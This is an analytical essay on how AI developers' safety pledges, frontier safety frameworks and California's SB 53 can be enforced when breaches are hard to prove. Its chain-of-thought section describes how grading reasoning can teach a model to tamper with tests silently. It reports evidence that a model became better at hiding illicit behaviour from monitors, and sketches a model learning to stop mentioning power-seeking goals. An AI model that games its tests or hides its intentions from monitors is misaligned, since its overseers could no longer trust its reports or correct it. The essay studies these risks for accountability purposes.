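# Enforcing AI developers' safety commitments when breaches are hard to prove

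## What AI developers promise, and the gap between knowing of a breach and proving it

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made public safety commitments about how they will build, test, secure and release their models. The main series of commitments began in 2023, and most are voluntary, made at governments' request or written into the companies' own policies. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has kept them, because much of the relevant conduct is private and many of the commitments depend on words like "adequate" and "robust", about which honest experts disagree. An employee may know that the company has broken a commitment but lack evidence that would satisfy a court, a regulator or a disciplinary tribunal. Lawyers, doctors and people who run hazardous plants have long faced a similar difficulty, and they deal with it through conscience, reputation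 and exclusion as well as law.

### The main kinds of promise

In July 2023 several leading companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour) and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model). They also promised to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new release. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

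Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which AGORA has archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In the extreme case, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

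A frontier safety framework, or frontier safety policy, is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. In his example, the capability is coaching a malicious actor through producing a chemical or biological weapon. A company whose model could do this would release it only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get the advice, and would store the model's weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it could not do both, it would neither deploy the model nor keep it.

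METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a policy of this kind. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. By METR's count, nine of the policies include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight include conditions for halting its development. The policies differ a good deal in strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes differences in thresholds, in how often companies test, and in whether the last resort is to delete a model's weights or only to pause work on it. Some of the language hardly amounts to a promise. For example, xAI's policy outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

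Companies also rewrite these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by various developers and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, readers could not learn from the developer's own account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. That figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the kind of commitment affected counts as enough. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with altered text under the same address or version label. Anyone who alleges a breach must first establish which text was in force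 at the time.

Governments are still collecting pledges. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which President Trump called "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that ten Dumfries House Principles followed in December, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among the signatories.

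### Observable, provable and contextual breaches

Economists who study contracts distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones, a distinction that fits AI developers' promises well. In models that go back to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, both parties to a contract can see some fact, such as the quality of the work, but neither can prove it to a court. The fact is observable but not verifiable, so no court can enforce a contract that depends on it. Similarly, a breach of a developer's promise is observable if people close to the conduct can recognise it, and provable if somebody can establish it before a formal decision-maker, meaning a court, regulator or tribunal that must find facts by a set procedure and standard of proof before it imposes a penalty.

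*"Observable" and "verifiable"* (Lind and Nyström, 2007) works through a standard example, a university teacher's effort, in detail. Two lecturers with the same training teach the same course to two groups of students. One updates the handouts and asks colleagues for recent examples. The other reuses last year's material, copies a multiple-choice exam from another university's website and talks only about research and hobbies over coffee, while students complain that the lectures seem unprepared. The head of department has no doubt who tried harder, but each piece of evidence against the second lecturer has an innocent explanation. The lecturer may have concluded after much thought that the old handouts were the best available, may not have wanted to bother busy colleagues, and may have been having marital problems that term.

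The lecturer's fault, if there is one, is also a contextual breach, meaning one that depends on purpose, circumstances or expert judgement. No rule forbids reusing handouts, but a lecturer who reuses them out of laziness breaches a duty, even though the handouts look the same whatever the reason.

Lind and Nyström tell the story to attack the distinction. They argue that provability comes in degrees and that the parties largely choose it in advance. A head of department who foresaw a dispute could have kept computer logs, recorded conversations on the premises and called students as witnesses. They draw on legal scholars who describe a trade-off in which the parties either spend effort early on precise terms or write "best effort" and spend it later, in court, showing what the phrase required. The surveillance they propose seems to have more drawbacks than they suppose, since people talk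 differently when a camera is running, and a log of hours spent on a file is a poor measure of care. But their main point still holds, and it applies more strongly to AI developers than to the parties to a contract. Those parties bargain over the wording and over who keeps which records, whereas a developer making a voluntary pledge has much more control over the wording and alone decides what to log. Where a breach would be hard to prove, this may be partly because the developer, which has the least interest in proof, arranged matters that way. It may also be because nobody yet knows how to write a precise version of the pledge. The White House text describes testing models for safety as an open area of scientific inquiry, and to a large extent it still is.

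### Which promises an outsider can check

Breaches of a promise to publish something by a set date are among the easiest to prove. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list, named six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had still not published a framework in late 2025, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Anyone could confirm this online. IBM and Samsung were marginal cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve signatories with a published framework.

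It is harder to hold a company to what the documents contain. The White House signatories promised "robust" red-teaming and "appropriately secure" storage for their weights, and the Seoul signatories added "adequately mitigated" and frequent use of "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria and found the commitments often too vague for a reader to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the median. After another round of updates, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that the policies have "weak teeth" and that some lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

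Testing shows why the vagueness is hard to remove. Karnofsky points out that a model which appears to lack a dangerous capability may reveal it when testers prompt it differently, train it a little further or give it better tools. A negative test result is therefore only as reliable as the testers' effort to find the capability. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. Colleagues who were present can tell whether a team really tried to do so, but this is hard to prove to anyone else.

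Promises about training methods are hard to enforce for a different reason, which is that the evidence is inside the company. If a company promises never to train its models on a certain kind of data, deciding what counts as a breach may take no expert judgement. But the evidence consists of code, logs and the memories of staff, and outsiders can seldom tell from the finished model how it was trained. The Seoul signatories promised transparency about how they carry out their commitments, but reserved the right to withhold sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. An outsider with full access to the records could determine whether the company had broken this kind of promise. Access would help less in a dispute about whether testing was adequate, because two experts could read the same records and disagree.

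### How much evidence is enough

Bayes' rule quantifies the gap between knowing of a breach and proving it. It multiplies the odds of a breach before considering any evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the company had broken its promise than if it had kept it. Suppose the initial chance of a breach is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If someone on a neighbouring team notices something four times more likely under a breach, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

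That is too little for a civil court, which decides on the balance of probabilities and so requires a probability above 50%. From the same starting point, the evidence would have to be more than nine times as likely if there was a breach as if there wasn't. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and don't define it as a number. If it is taken to mean 95%, the evidence would have to be 171 times as likely.

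A colleague can reasonably react to much less. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the odds that it is right exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly doing nothing. If needless wariness does a quarter of the harm of misplaced trust, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. The colleague at 31% is above that threshold, and might read the next safety report more closely or ask to see the raw results. In cases like this one the suspicion would be wrong about seven times in ten, which is a good reason to keep the reaction mild.

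Suppose instead that an insider has evidence twenty times more likely if there was a breach than if there wasn't. The odds of a breach are then 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%, which would satisfy a civil court if it could see what the insider sees, but usually it cannot. For example, the record might show a full set of safety tests, finished in four days and signed. A member of the team knows that the same tests took three weeks on the previous model, that a manager had just moved the best tester to another project, and that people went quiet when somebody asked about it. The insider recognizes the significance of these facts from years of seeing how the team normally works, and cannot hand over that experience with the documents.

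The tribunal hears only testimony, so it has to estimate how often an employee would give such testimony about an honest company, by mistake or out of a grudge. If it puts the chance of hearing this story at 60% where there was a breach and 15% where there was none, the likelihood ratio is four, compared with twenty for the evidence the insider saw. The tribunal therefore ends at a 31% probability of a breach, the same as the neighbouring colleague.

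The figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on the starting probability. Someone who trusts the company enough to start at 2% would reach only 29% on the insider's evidence. However, independent evidence accumulates quickly. Two unrelated observations, each four times likelier if there was a breach than if there wasn't, are together sixteen times likelier and raise the original 10% to 64%. Staff who compare notes can therefore become fairly sure of a breach that none of them could have established alone, provided they are not all repeating the same rumour.

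### What can make a developer comply

Some people keep a promise because breaking it would feel wrong, even if nobody would ever find out. They have internalised the norm, which then needs no evidence beyond what they know of their own conduct. An engineer who ran sham tests knows what she did, even if nobody else can prove it. But she can persuade herself that the tests were adequate, which is easy to do when the promise is contextual.

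A non-legal sanction is a penalty that others impose without legal process, such as criticism, lost reputation, refusal to cooperate or exclusion. It takes effect when enough people are confident, by their own standards, that a breach happened. Non-legal sanctions can therefore punish conduct that no court could, but they can also punish innocent developers. A legal penalty requires a legal duty and proof to a formal decision-maker that the developer broke it. Most voluntary pledges create no such duty by themselves, though California and the European Union now give some legal force to frontier safety policies.

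It also matters whether a sanction falls on a company or a person. The heads of the companies signed the White House accord of 2026 by hand, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, but the text commits "each of our companies" to the controls and audits. Since a company has no conscience, a moral bond can work only on its staff and directors. A fine or a loss of customers hurts the company, and through it shareholders and employees who had no part in the decision, while the manager who made it may have left. Contempt from colleagues, or trouble finding the next job, can affect that manager directly. But when a large organisation breaks a promise, many people have often contributed. An executive brings a launch date forward, a team shortens its tests to fit, and somebody else writes the report in good faith. To punish any one of them fairly, others would need to know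 who understood what at the time, which can be harder to establish than the breach itself.

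## Two promises whose breach is hard to prove

Outsiders can seldom check promises about training methods. The best documented of these is the promise not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally exposed this reasoning to the training signal. Their disclosures make it possible to work out what an outsider would have had to prove, and how much of that an outsider could have proved. Researchers have also proposed that companies promise to be honest with their own AI systems in certain situations. If a company broke that promise, even the system it lied to could not detect the lie.

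### How a grader can teach a model to hide its intentions

Developers read chains of thought because models often write down what they are about to do, even when it is cheating. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a model partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass, while a second model read its reasoning, actions and final answers. The second model was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the first model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its environments, and staff noticed both.

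The written reasoning is most useful on hard tasks. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that today's standard models cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A harmful plan with many steps will therefore probably show up in the text, while harm that takes little thought may not. Models also seem bad at censoring their reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words, and no current frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The paper warns that monitoring could still become less reliable if developers put training pressure on the reasoning itself.

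That pressure comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored above average. The grader may be code that runs tests or another language model that applies a rubric. Each recorded attempt is called an episode or a trajectory.

Suppose a model can either do a programming task honestly, which passes the tests 40% of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always passes. At the start, it tampers in 10% of its attempts, and in nine out of ten of those it writes its plan to tamper in its reasoning. The grader cannot detect tampering from the finished code, but it can check the reasoning, and it gives zero to any attempt that contains such a plan. Honest attempts then score 0.4 on average, tampering with a written plan scores 0, and tampering without one scores 1. The average over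 all attempts is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.37.

Training therefore makes announced tampering rarer and unannounced tampering much more common. Honest work becomes slightly more common at first, but once announced tampering has almost disappeared, the average rises above 0.4 and honest work declines too. In this simple model, the system ends up tampering silently nearly all the time. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system planning to deceive anyone.

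If the grader had seen only the code, training would also have produced a model that tampers. But nothing would have discouraged that model from writing about the tampering in its reasoning, and staff who read the reasoning could have found and fixed the weak tests.

### The wording of the promises

In the same publication, OpenAI refers to its "ongoing commitment" to "not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models" ("CoT" means chain of thought). This is one of the firmer promises in the field, but it still gives OpenAI considerable leeway. "Frontier" excludes older and weaker models, and it's unclear whether a fast model such as GPT-5.4 Instant counts as a frontier reasoning model.

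The word "directly" matters more, because a company could keep the promise as worded and still lose the ability to monitor its models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two indirect routes by which reasoning can become less informative. Training a model on its final answers can also change how it reasons. And OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text that older models wrote, so a new model may pick up undesirable patterns from an old one. Redwood thinks either effect could easily be larger than that of a small amount of accidental grading.

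The commitment also does not mention purpose or knowledge, so read literally, it covers accidents. OpenAI could reply that a commitment describes a policy, and that a bug is not a policy. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR a narrower assurance about GPT-5, denying only direct training pressure to "hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning". A company could truthfully give the same assurance even if it graded reasoning for some other purpose and never studied whether this encouraged concealment.

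The Frontier Model Forum recommended a weaker norm in January 2026: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" The Forum explains that, "where appropriate", developers should "avoid training the CoT for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". It adds that other considerations may override this advice. For example, process supervision, in which a grader scores the steps of the reasoning as well as the result, might prove worth the loss of monitorability.

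These qualifications are reasonable as research advice, since nobody yet knows whether process supervision is the safer method, but they are nearly useless as a standard for judging conduct. A developer that penalised every announced intention to cheat, as in the example above, could sincerely say that it wanted better actions, so the norm seems to permit such training. The Forum also does not recommend that companies publish internal chains of thought, so that they feel no pressure to tidy them up for the public. This may well protect the reasoning, but it lets a company follow the norm while withholding evidence that an outsider might use to detect a breach.

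On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". A description of a company's practice misleads people if it is false, but the company can change the practice the following month without breaking its word.

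### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much this had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

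Anthropic had already noticed a separate, much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. For Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, the cause seems to have been an unclear policy. Anthropic had apparently not decided whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning at all, so it is hard to say that it broke a promise.

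Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, gave different figures. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes estimates of 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6, and four newer models were also affected. The April figure counts episodes in which reward code could see the reasoning, whereas the August figures count only those that Anthropic then trained on, which may explain part of the difference. The August figures are all lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed before it found more on further analysis.

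By August Anthropic also had some evidence of harm. According to Mowshowitz, the company believed that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, likewise notes that Mythos Preview, which had the highest rate of leakage, was noticeably better at concealing illicit behaviour when monitors could read its reasoning. This suggests that the leaks did harm, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, which might have made it better at concealment anyway.

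Anthropic has since begun hiding reasoning from graders by default and installing tripwires that detect leaks. A news item on Webull, an investment platform, gives the target as below 0.1% of episodes.

Readers of the April disclosure disagreed about whether the exposed reasoning could have affected rewards. Some argued that it was irrelevant to the tasks. If a program checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the score does not depend on the model's reasoning, and a grader that receives the reasoning without using it puts no pressure on what the model writes there. Others replied that many graders are language models, whose rubrics may well include general rules of good behaviour. Even a grader instructed to judge only whether the task was complete would probably mark down an attempt in which the model wrote that it was going to cheat.

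The second group has the stronger argument, at least for some of the episodes. Anthropic stated that the code that received the reasoning included preference models in some cases, and that this "would have applied some supervision to chains-of-thought". A preference model is a trained model that scores responses by how good they seem, so anything in the text can affect the score. The amount of pressure on the reasoning depends on how many of the exposed episodes these models graded and how the reasoning affected their scores. Someone with access could measure that effect directly by keeping the model's final output fixed, replacing its reasoning with different text, and checking whether the score changes.

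### What OpenAI's tests could rule out

OpenAI made a similar disclosure later in 2026. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, run it on earlier training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI had named this model in the same sentence that restated its commitment, as the first whose system card would report how well it can control its reasoning.

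OpenAI then checked for damage. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it, but had slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful the reasoning is to a monitor, and found it fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also cited several experiments in which deliberately grading reasoning did not change various properties of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments put more samples under pressure than the accident had in any released model.

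Redwood's reviewers found most of this persuasive. They had feared a large and easily measured effect, and the tests indicated that this was unlikely. They judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. They also estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a goal of acquiring power.

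The tests could not rule out a small but harmful effect. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning, so such a comparison would miss a 1% difference caused by the reasoning. Redwood describes a scenario in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only in those. Over training, the model learns not to mention such goals. The rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score does not change.

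The penalty in this scenario would fall on 1.5% × 0.1% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) if the run came to ten trillion, as Redwood guesses it might have. Whether that is enough to change what a model reveals depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI did not publish because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood calls it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. The experiments with deliberate grading provide some evidence, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear much faster.

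Even in this scenario, if the model tried to do something damaging, its reasoning would probably reveal it. The main loss would be earlier evidence that the model's goals were wrong, and later models trained on its outputs might also leave such goals out of their reasoning. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may well be right, since they can read the trajectories and could have noticed a model that mentioned such goals even one time in a thousand.

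How convincing the disclosure is therefore depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. If the undisclosed facts support the company, Redwood finds OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable. If the reader ignores every claim for which OpenAI gave no evidence, the case is a bit weaker. If the reader assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure, the disclosure is "absolutely not convincing". In court, opposing counsel would argue for this last reading.

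Redwood had seen the disclosure in draft and at first could not evaluate some of its key claims. OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions, so the review led the company to publish more than it had planned. But the size of the run stayed secret. A company could show such a figure to an outsider in confidence even if it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic, for example, let METR see all the text it had redacted from its 2025 pilot risk report and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

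### What a tribunal would have had to establish

If these promises had been legally binding, a complainant would have had to show that the company trained on the reasoning. The complainant would probably also have had to show that the company knew or should have known it was doing so, to establish fault, and that harm followed, to obtain any substantial remedy.

With full access, it looks easy to prove that a grader received the reasoning, since code and logs record the grader's input. OpenAI's detector checked for this automatically in old training runs. But a lawyer for the company could argue that a grader applied no "optimization pressure" if it ignored the reasoning it received. The tribunal would then have to determine whether the reasoning changed the scores, and OpenAI's own comparison could not settle that for small changes.

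Neither company's disclosure suggests that anyone exposed the reasoning on purpose. Carelessness is easier to argue than intent, because a spot check can reveal the exposure. If a share *p* of training attempts is affected, a person who reads the grader's input for 100 randomly chosen attempts has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 of seeing at least one affected attempt.

| Model | Share affected | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 |
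|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April figure) | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (August figure) | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (August figure) | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | under 0.01% | under 1% |

Someone reading attempts for an afternoon would almost certainly have found the leak in Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had reason to look because of the earlier error in Opus 4.6. This makes a fairly strong case for negligence. In the company's defence, the reader would have had to know that visible reasoning was a fault, many teams build training environments, and the check seems obvious partly because the leak is now known. The defence is much stronger for the smallest leaks, since reading 100 attempts would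 usually have found nothing.

The leak's effect on the model would be the hardest to prove. Ideally the tribunal would compare the released model with one trained identically except for the leak, but only the company could produce such a model, and repeating a frontier training run is expensive. Without that comparison, the complainant would have to argue from the model's behaviour, which can have other causes. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained two models that both learned to cheat on programming tasks. Only the model trained with a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point, wrote reasoning that did not match what it did. Two runs are not much evidence, but a company's expert witness could cite them to offer another explanation for misleading reasoning.

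All of this depends on someone complaining, and without the disclosures it is hard to see who would have. Users of Anthropic's models generally see automatic summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text. Even an outsider with the full text would have learned little, because a well-behaved model and a model that has learned in training to conceal misbehavior both write innocent-looking reasoning. Evidence that is equally likely with or without a breach does not change the odds that one occurred. A model's unusual skill at concealment might have aroused suspicion, but it could hardly have shown what caused that skill.

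The companies' own staff did not know about the breach either, at least for a time, whereas the lecturer who reused handouts knew how much work had gone into the course. An employee who looked in the right place would have recognised the breach, but apparently nobody did for several generations of models. Once the companies looked, they could easily document the exposure, and only its consequences remained in doubt. A promise of this kind therefore needs a dedicated check for breaches, carried out by an employee, an automated detector or an outside assessor with an employee's access.

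Saying nothing would also have been easier for Anthropic and OpenAI. In autumn 2025 neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had said publicly whether it trained on its models' reasoning, so neither had a public promise on this to break. Anthropic and OpenAI had made public statements about it, looked for failures and published what they found. Redwood Research thanked OpenAI for its openness, and Anthropic's August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company despite the failures it described. If the critics had been harsher, the next company to find such a leak might have kept it secret.

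### Promises of honesty towards AI systems

Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs*, published by Redwood Research, proposes that companies promise not to deceive their models in certain situations. The purpose is largely practical, since a company might one day want to reward a model, perhaps with computing time, for evidence that its goals differ from those its developers intended. The offer works only if the model believes it, and models have good reason to doubt it because developers constantly test them in made-up scenarios.

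Finnveden's proposal would still let a company stage a fake opportunity to seize power and see whether the model takes it, feed the model false information about weapons, or mislead it about the safety measures around it. But the company could not fake the kinds of deals it may later need to make in earnest, including payment for revealing goals, for showing full ability in a capability test, or for helping with safety research.

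Whether an offer to a model is allowed can depend on who appears to make it and whether the company intends to honor it. For example, an experimenter might offer a model computing time in return for an honest account of its goals. If the company intends to provide it, this is the kind of deal the policy exists to protect. If the experimenter only wants to see what the model will answer, the offer is a forbidden lie. But if the scenario presents the offer as coming from a criminal or a foreign adversary, the company may fake it, since it has no interest in making such offers credible. Finnveden would also forbid scenarios that are too similar to the protected ones, but concedes that this criterion is vague. A breach of this policy is almost purely contextual, because a transcript alone may not show what the experimenter intended to do afterwards.

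One remedy is to mark the statements that have to be true. Finnveden suggests a special string of text that the company uses only when it is being honest. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a rough proposal from a research organisation, applies this idea to an imaginary company, MAGMA. MAGMA promises not to lie intentionally in any statement between two "honesty tags". Only designated administrators may use the tags, and filters remove them from everyone else's messages. MAGMA logs every authorised use, and a compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report.

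Most of this would make a breach easier to prove. An investigator could check whether each logged statement was true, which is a much narrower question than whether an experiment too closely resembled a deal. This illustrates Lind and Nyström's point that the parties partly choose how provable a breach will be. Some gaps remain. The promise allows false statements between the tags in the data from which a model first learns language, so that the model can read real discussions of the policy. It also allows testers to lie between the tags when a model must withstand arbitrary inputs and the company cannot filter out the tags, provided that they have trained that model not to trust the tags. An investigator would therefore need to know which version of the model received a statement and what that version had been trained to expect. The promise also covers only intentional deception, so an administrator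 who passed on a false assurance in good faith would not have broken it.

The model can check very little of this. Its developer selects its training data, controls its inputs in use, and could in principle teach it a false version of the policy. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could verify unaided. A secret key can prove who sent a message, but the model would have to rely on outside software to check the proof, and the developer could tamper with that software too. Forethought has some hope that a public record would help. If companies adopt such policies early and people argue about them online, later models may find those arguments in their training data and judge that they would be hard to fake. MAGMA also promises not to remove examples of its own violations from that data.

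A deceived model may never learn what happened after the conversation ended, and no law protects it from fraud, whereas a person who has been cheated can usually find out eventually and complain to someone. The witnesses to the deception are the staff who designed the experiment, which is presumably why Forethought's draft encourages whistleblowing and forbids retaliation.

Both proposals also rely on keeping records. Finnveden wants companies to compensate models that suffered from helping them, especially if the model was deceived, and to save the model weights and prompts needed to work out later what was owed. He expects much more capable AI systems to eventually be very good at investigating the past. A lie that nobody can prove today might then become provable, if the company has kept the records.

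## What courts and regulators can enforce

A legal penalty can deter a company even if its leaders feel no shame and it has no reputation to lose, provided the penalty is likely and large enough. In a formula that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, the law deters a developer from breaking a promise when *p* × *F* is at least *g*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *g* is what the developer gains from the breach. Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests saves a developer $10 million, and that the state would prove this and collect a penalty 5% of the time. The penalty would have to be at least $200 million to deter the developer.

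When breaches are hard to prove, *p* is low, so a fine has to be huge to deter them. Courts also make mistakes. A developer that ran all its tests might still have a 1% chance of losing, perhaps because a former employee with a grudge made a convincing witness. Honest conduct then lowers the chance of a penalty from 5% to 1% rather than to zero. If *q* is the innocent developer's chance of a penalty, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *g*. The fine has to rise to $250 million, and an innocent developer would pay $2.5 million on average.

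Lowering the standard of proof allows a smaller fine but raises the expected fine for innocent developers. Suppose it raises the chance of a penalty to 20% for a guilty developer and 8% for an innocent one. A fine of about $83 million is now enough to deter a breach, but the innocent developer's expected fine rises to about $6.7 million.

If the fine is just large enough to deter, an innocent developer can expect to pay *g* / (*p*/*q* − 1) in fines. For a given breach, this amount depends only on *p*/*q*, which is how many times likelier a penalty is for the guilty than for the innocent. The state therefore needs better evidence to deter the same breach at less cost to innocent developers. A developer that expects to pay for promises it has kept can also avoid this by promising less.

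### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which fix in advance what counts as a breach, from standards, which leave much of that to a judge. "Run these twelve tests for at least three weeks before release" is a rule, and "test adequately" is a standard. It is easier to tell whether a developer has broken a rule, since logs can record how long the tests ran. But a developer can comply by running twelve weak tests for three weeks, while one that finds a better method and finishes in ten days is in breach. Under a standard, weak testing is a breach, but the judge has to recognise that the tests are weak, and expert witnesses may disagree about that.

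California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses both rules and standards. One rule defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 is outside the law, however dangerous its model. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Other provisions are standards, such as the exception for statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". After the governor signed the bill, Lawfare published an argument that officials should settle ambiguous terms in California's new AI laws before the laws took effect, partly to give judges something to apply.

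### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these, but a developer must comply with whatever it has written, so a previously voluntary promise becomes a legal duty.

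The duties differ greatly in what the state would have to prove:

| Duty of a large frontier developer | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and review it yearly | The document is missing, or no review took place |
| Publish a transparency report by the time a new model is released | The report is missing or incomplete |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | No summary arrived |
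| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | The event met the definition, and the developer knew of it |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The statement was false and important, and either dishonest or unreasonable |
| Comply with its own framework | What the framework required, and what the developer did |

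Only the state's Attorney General may sue, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day. A certain penalty of $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than that to the company, and a 5% chance of the same penalty would deter only those worth less than $50,000. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost several million dollars.

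The chance of a penalty depends on how the state learns of a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom the law protects from retaliation) and the Attorney General's own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, is more favourable. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise and should design their own practices, while government bodies verify their claims. But it too concludes that California must strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

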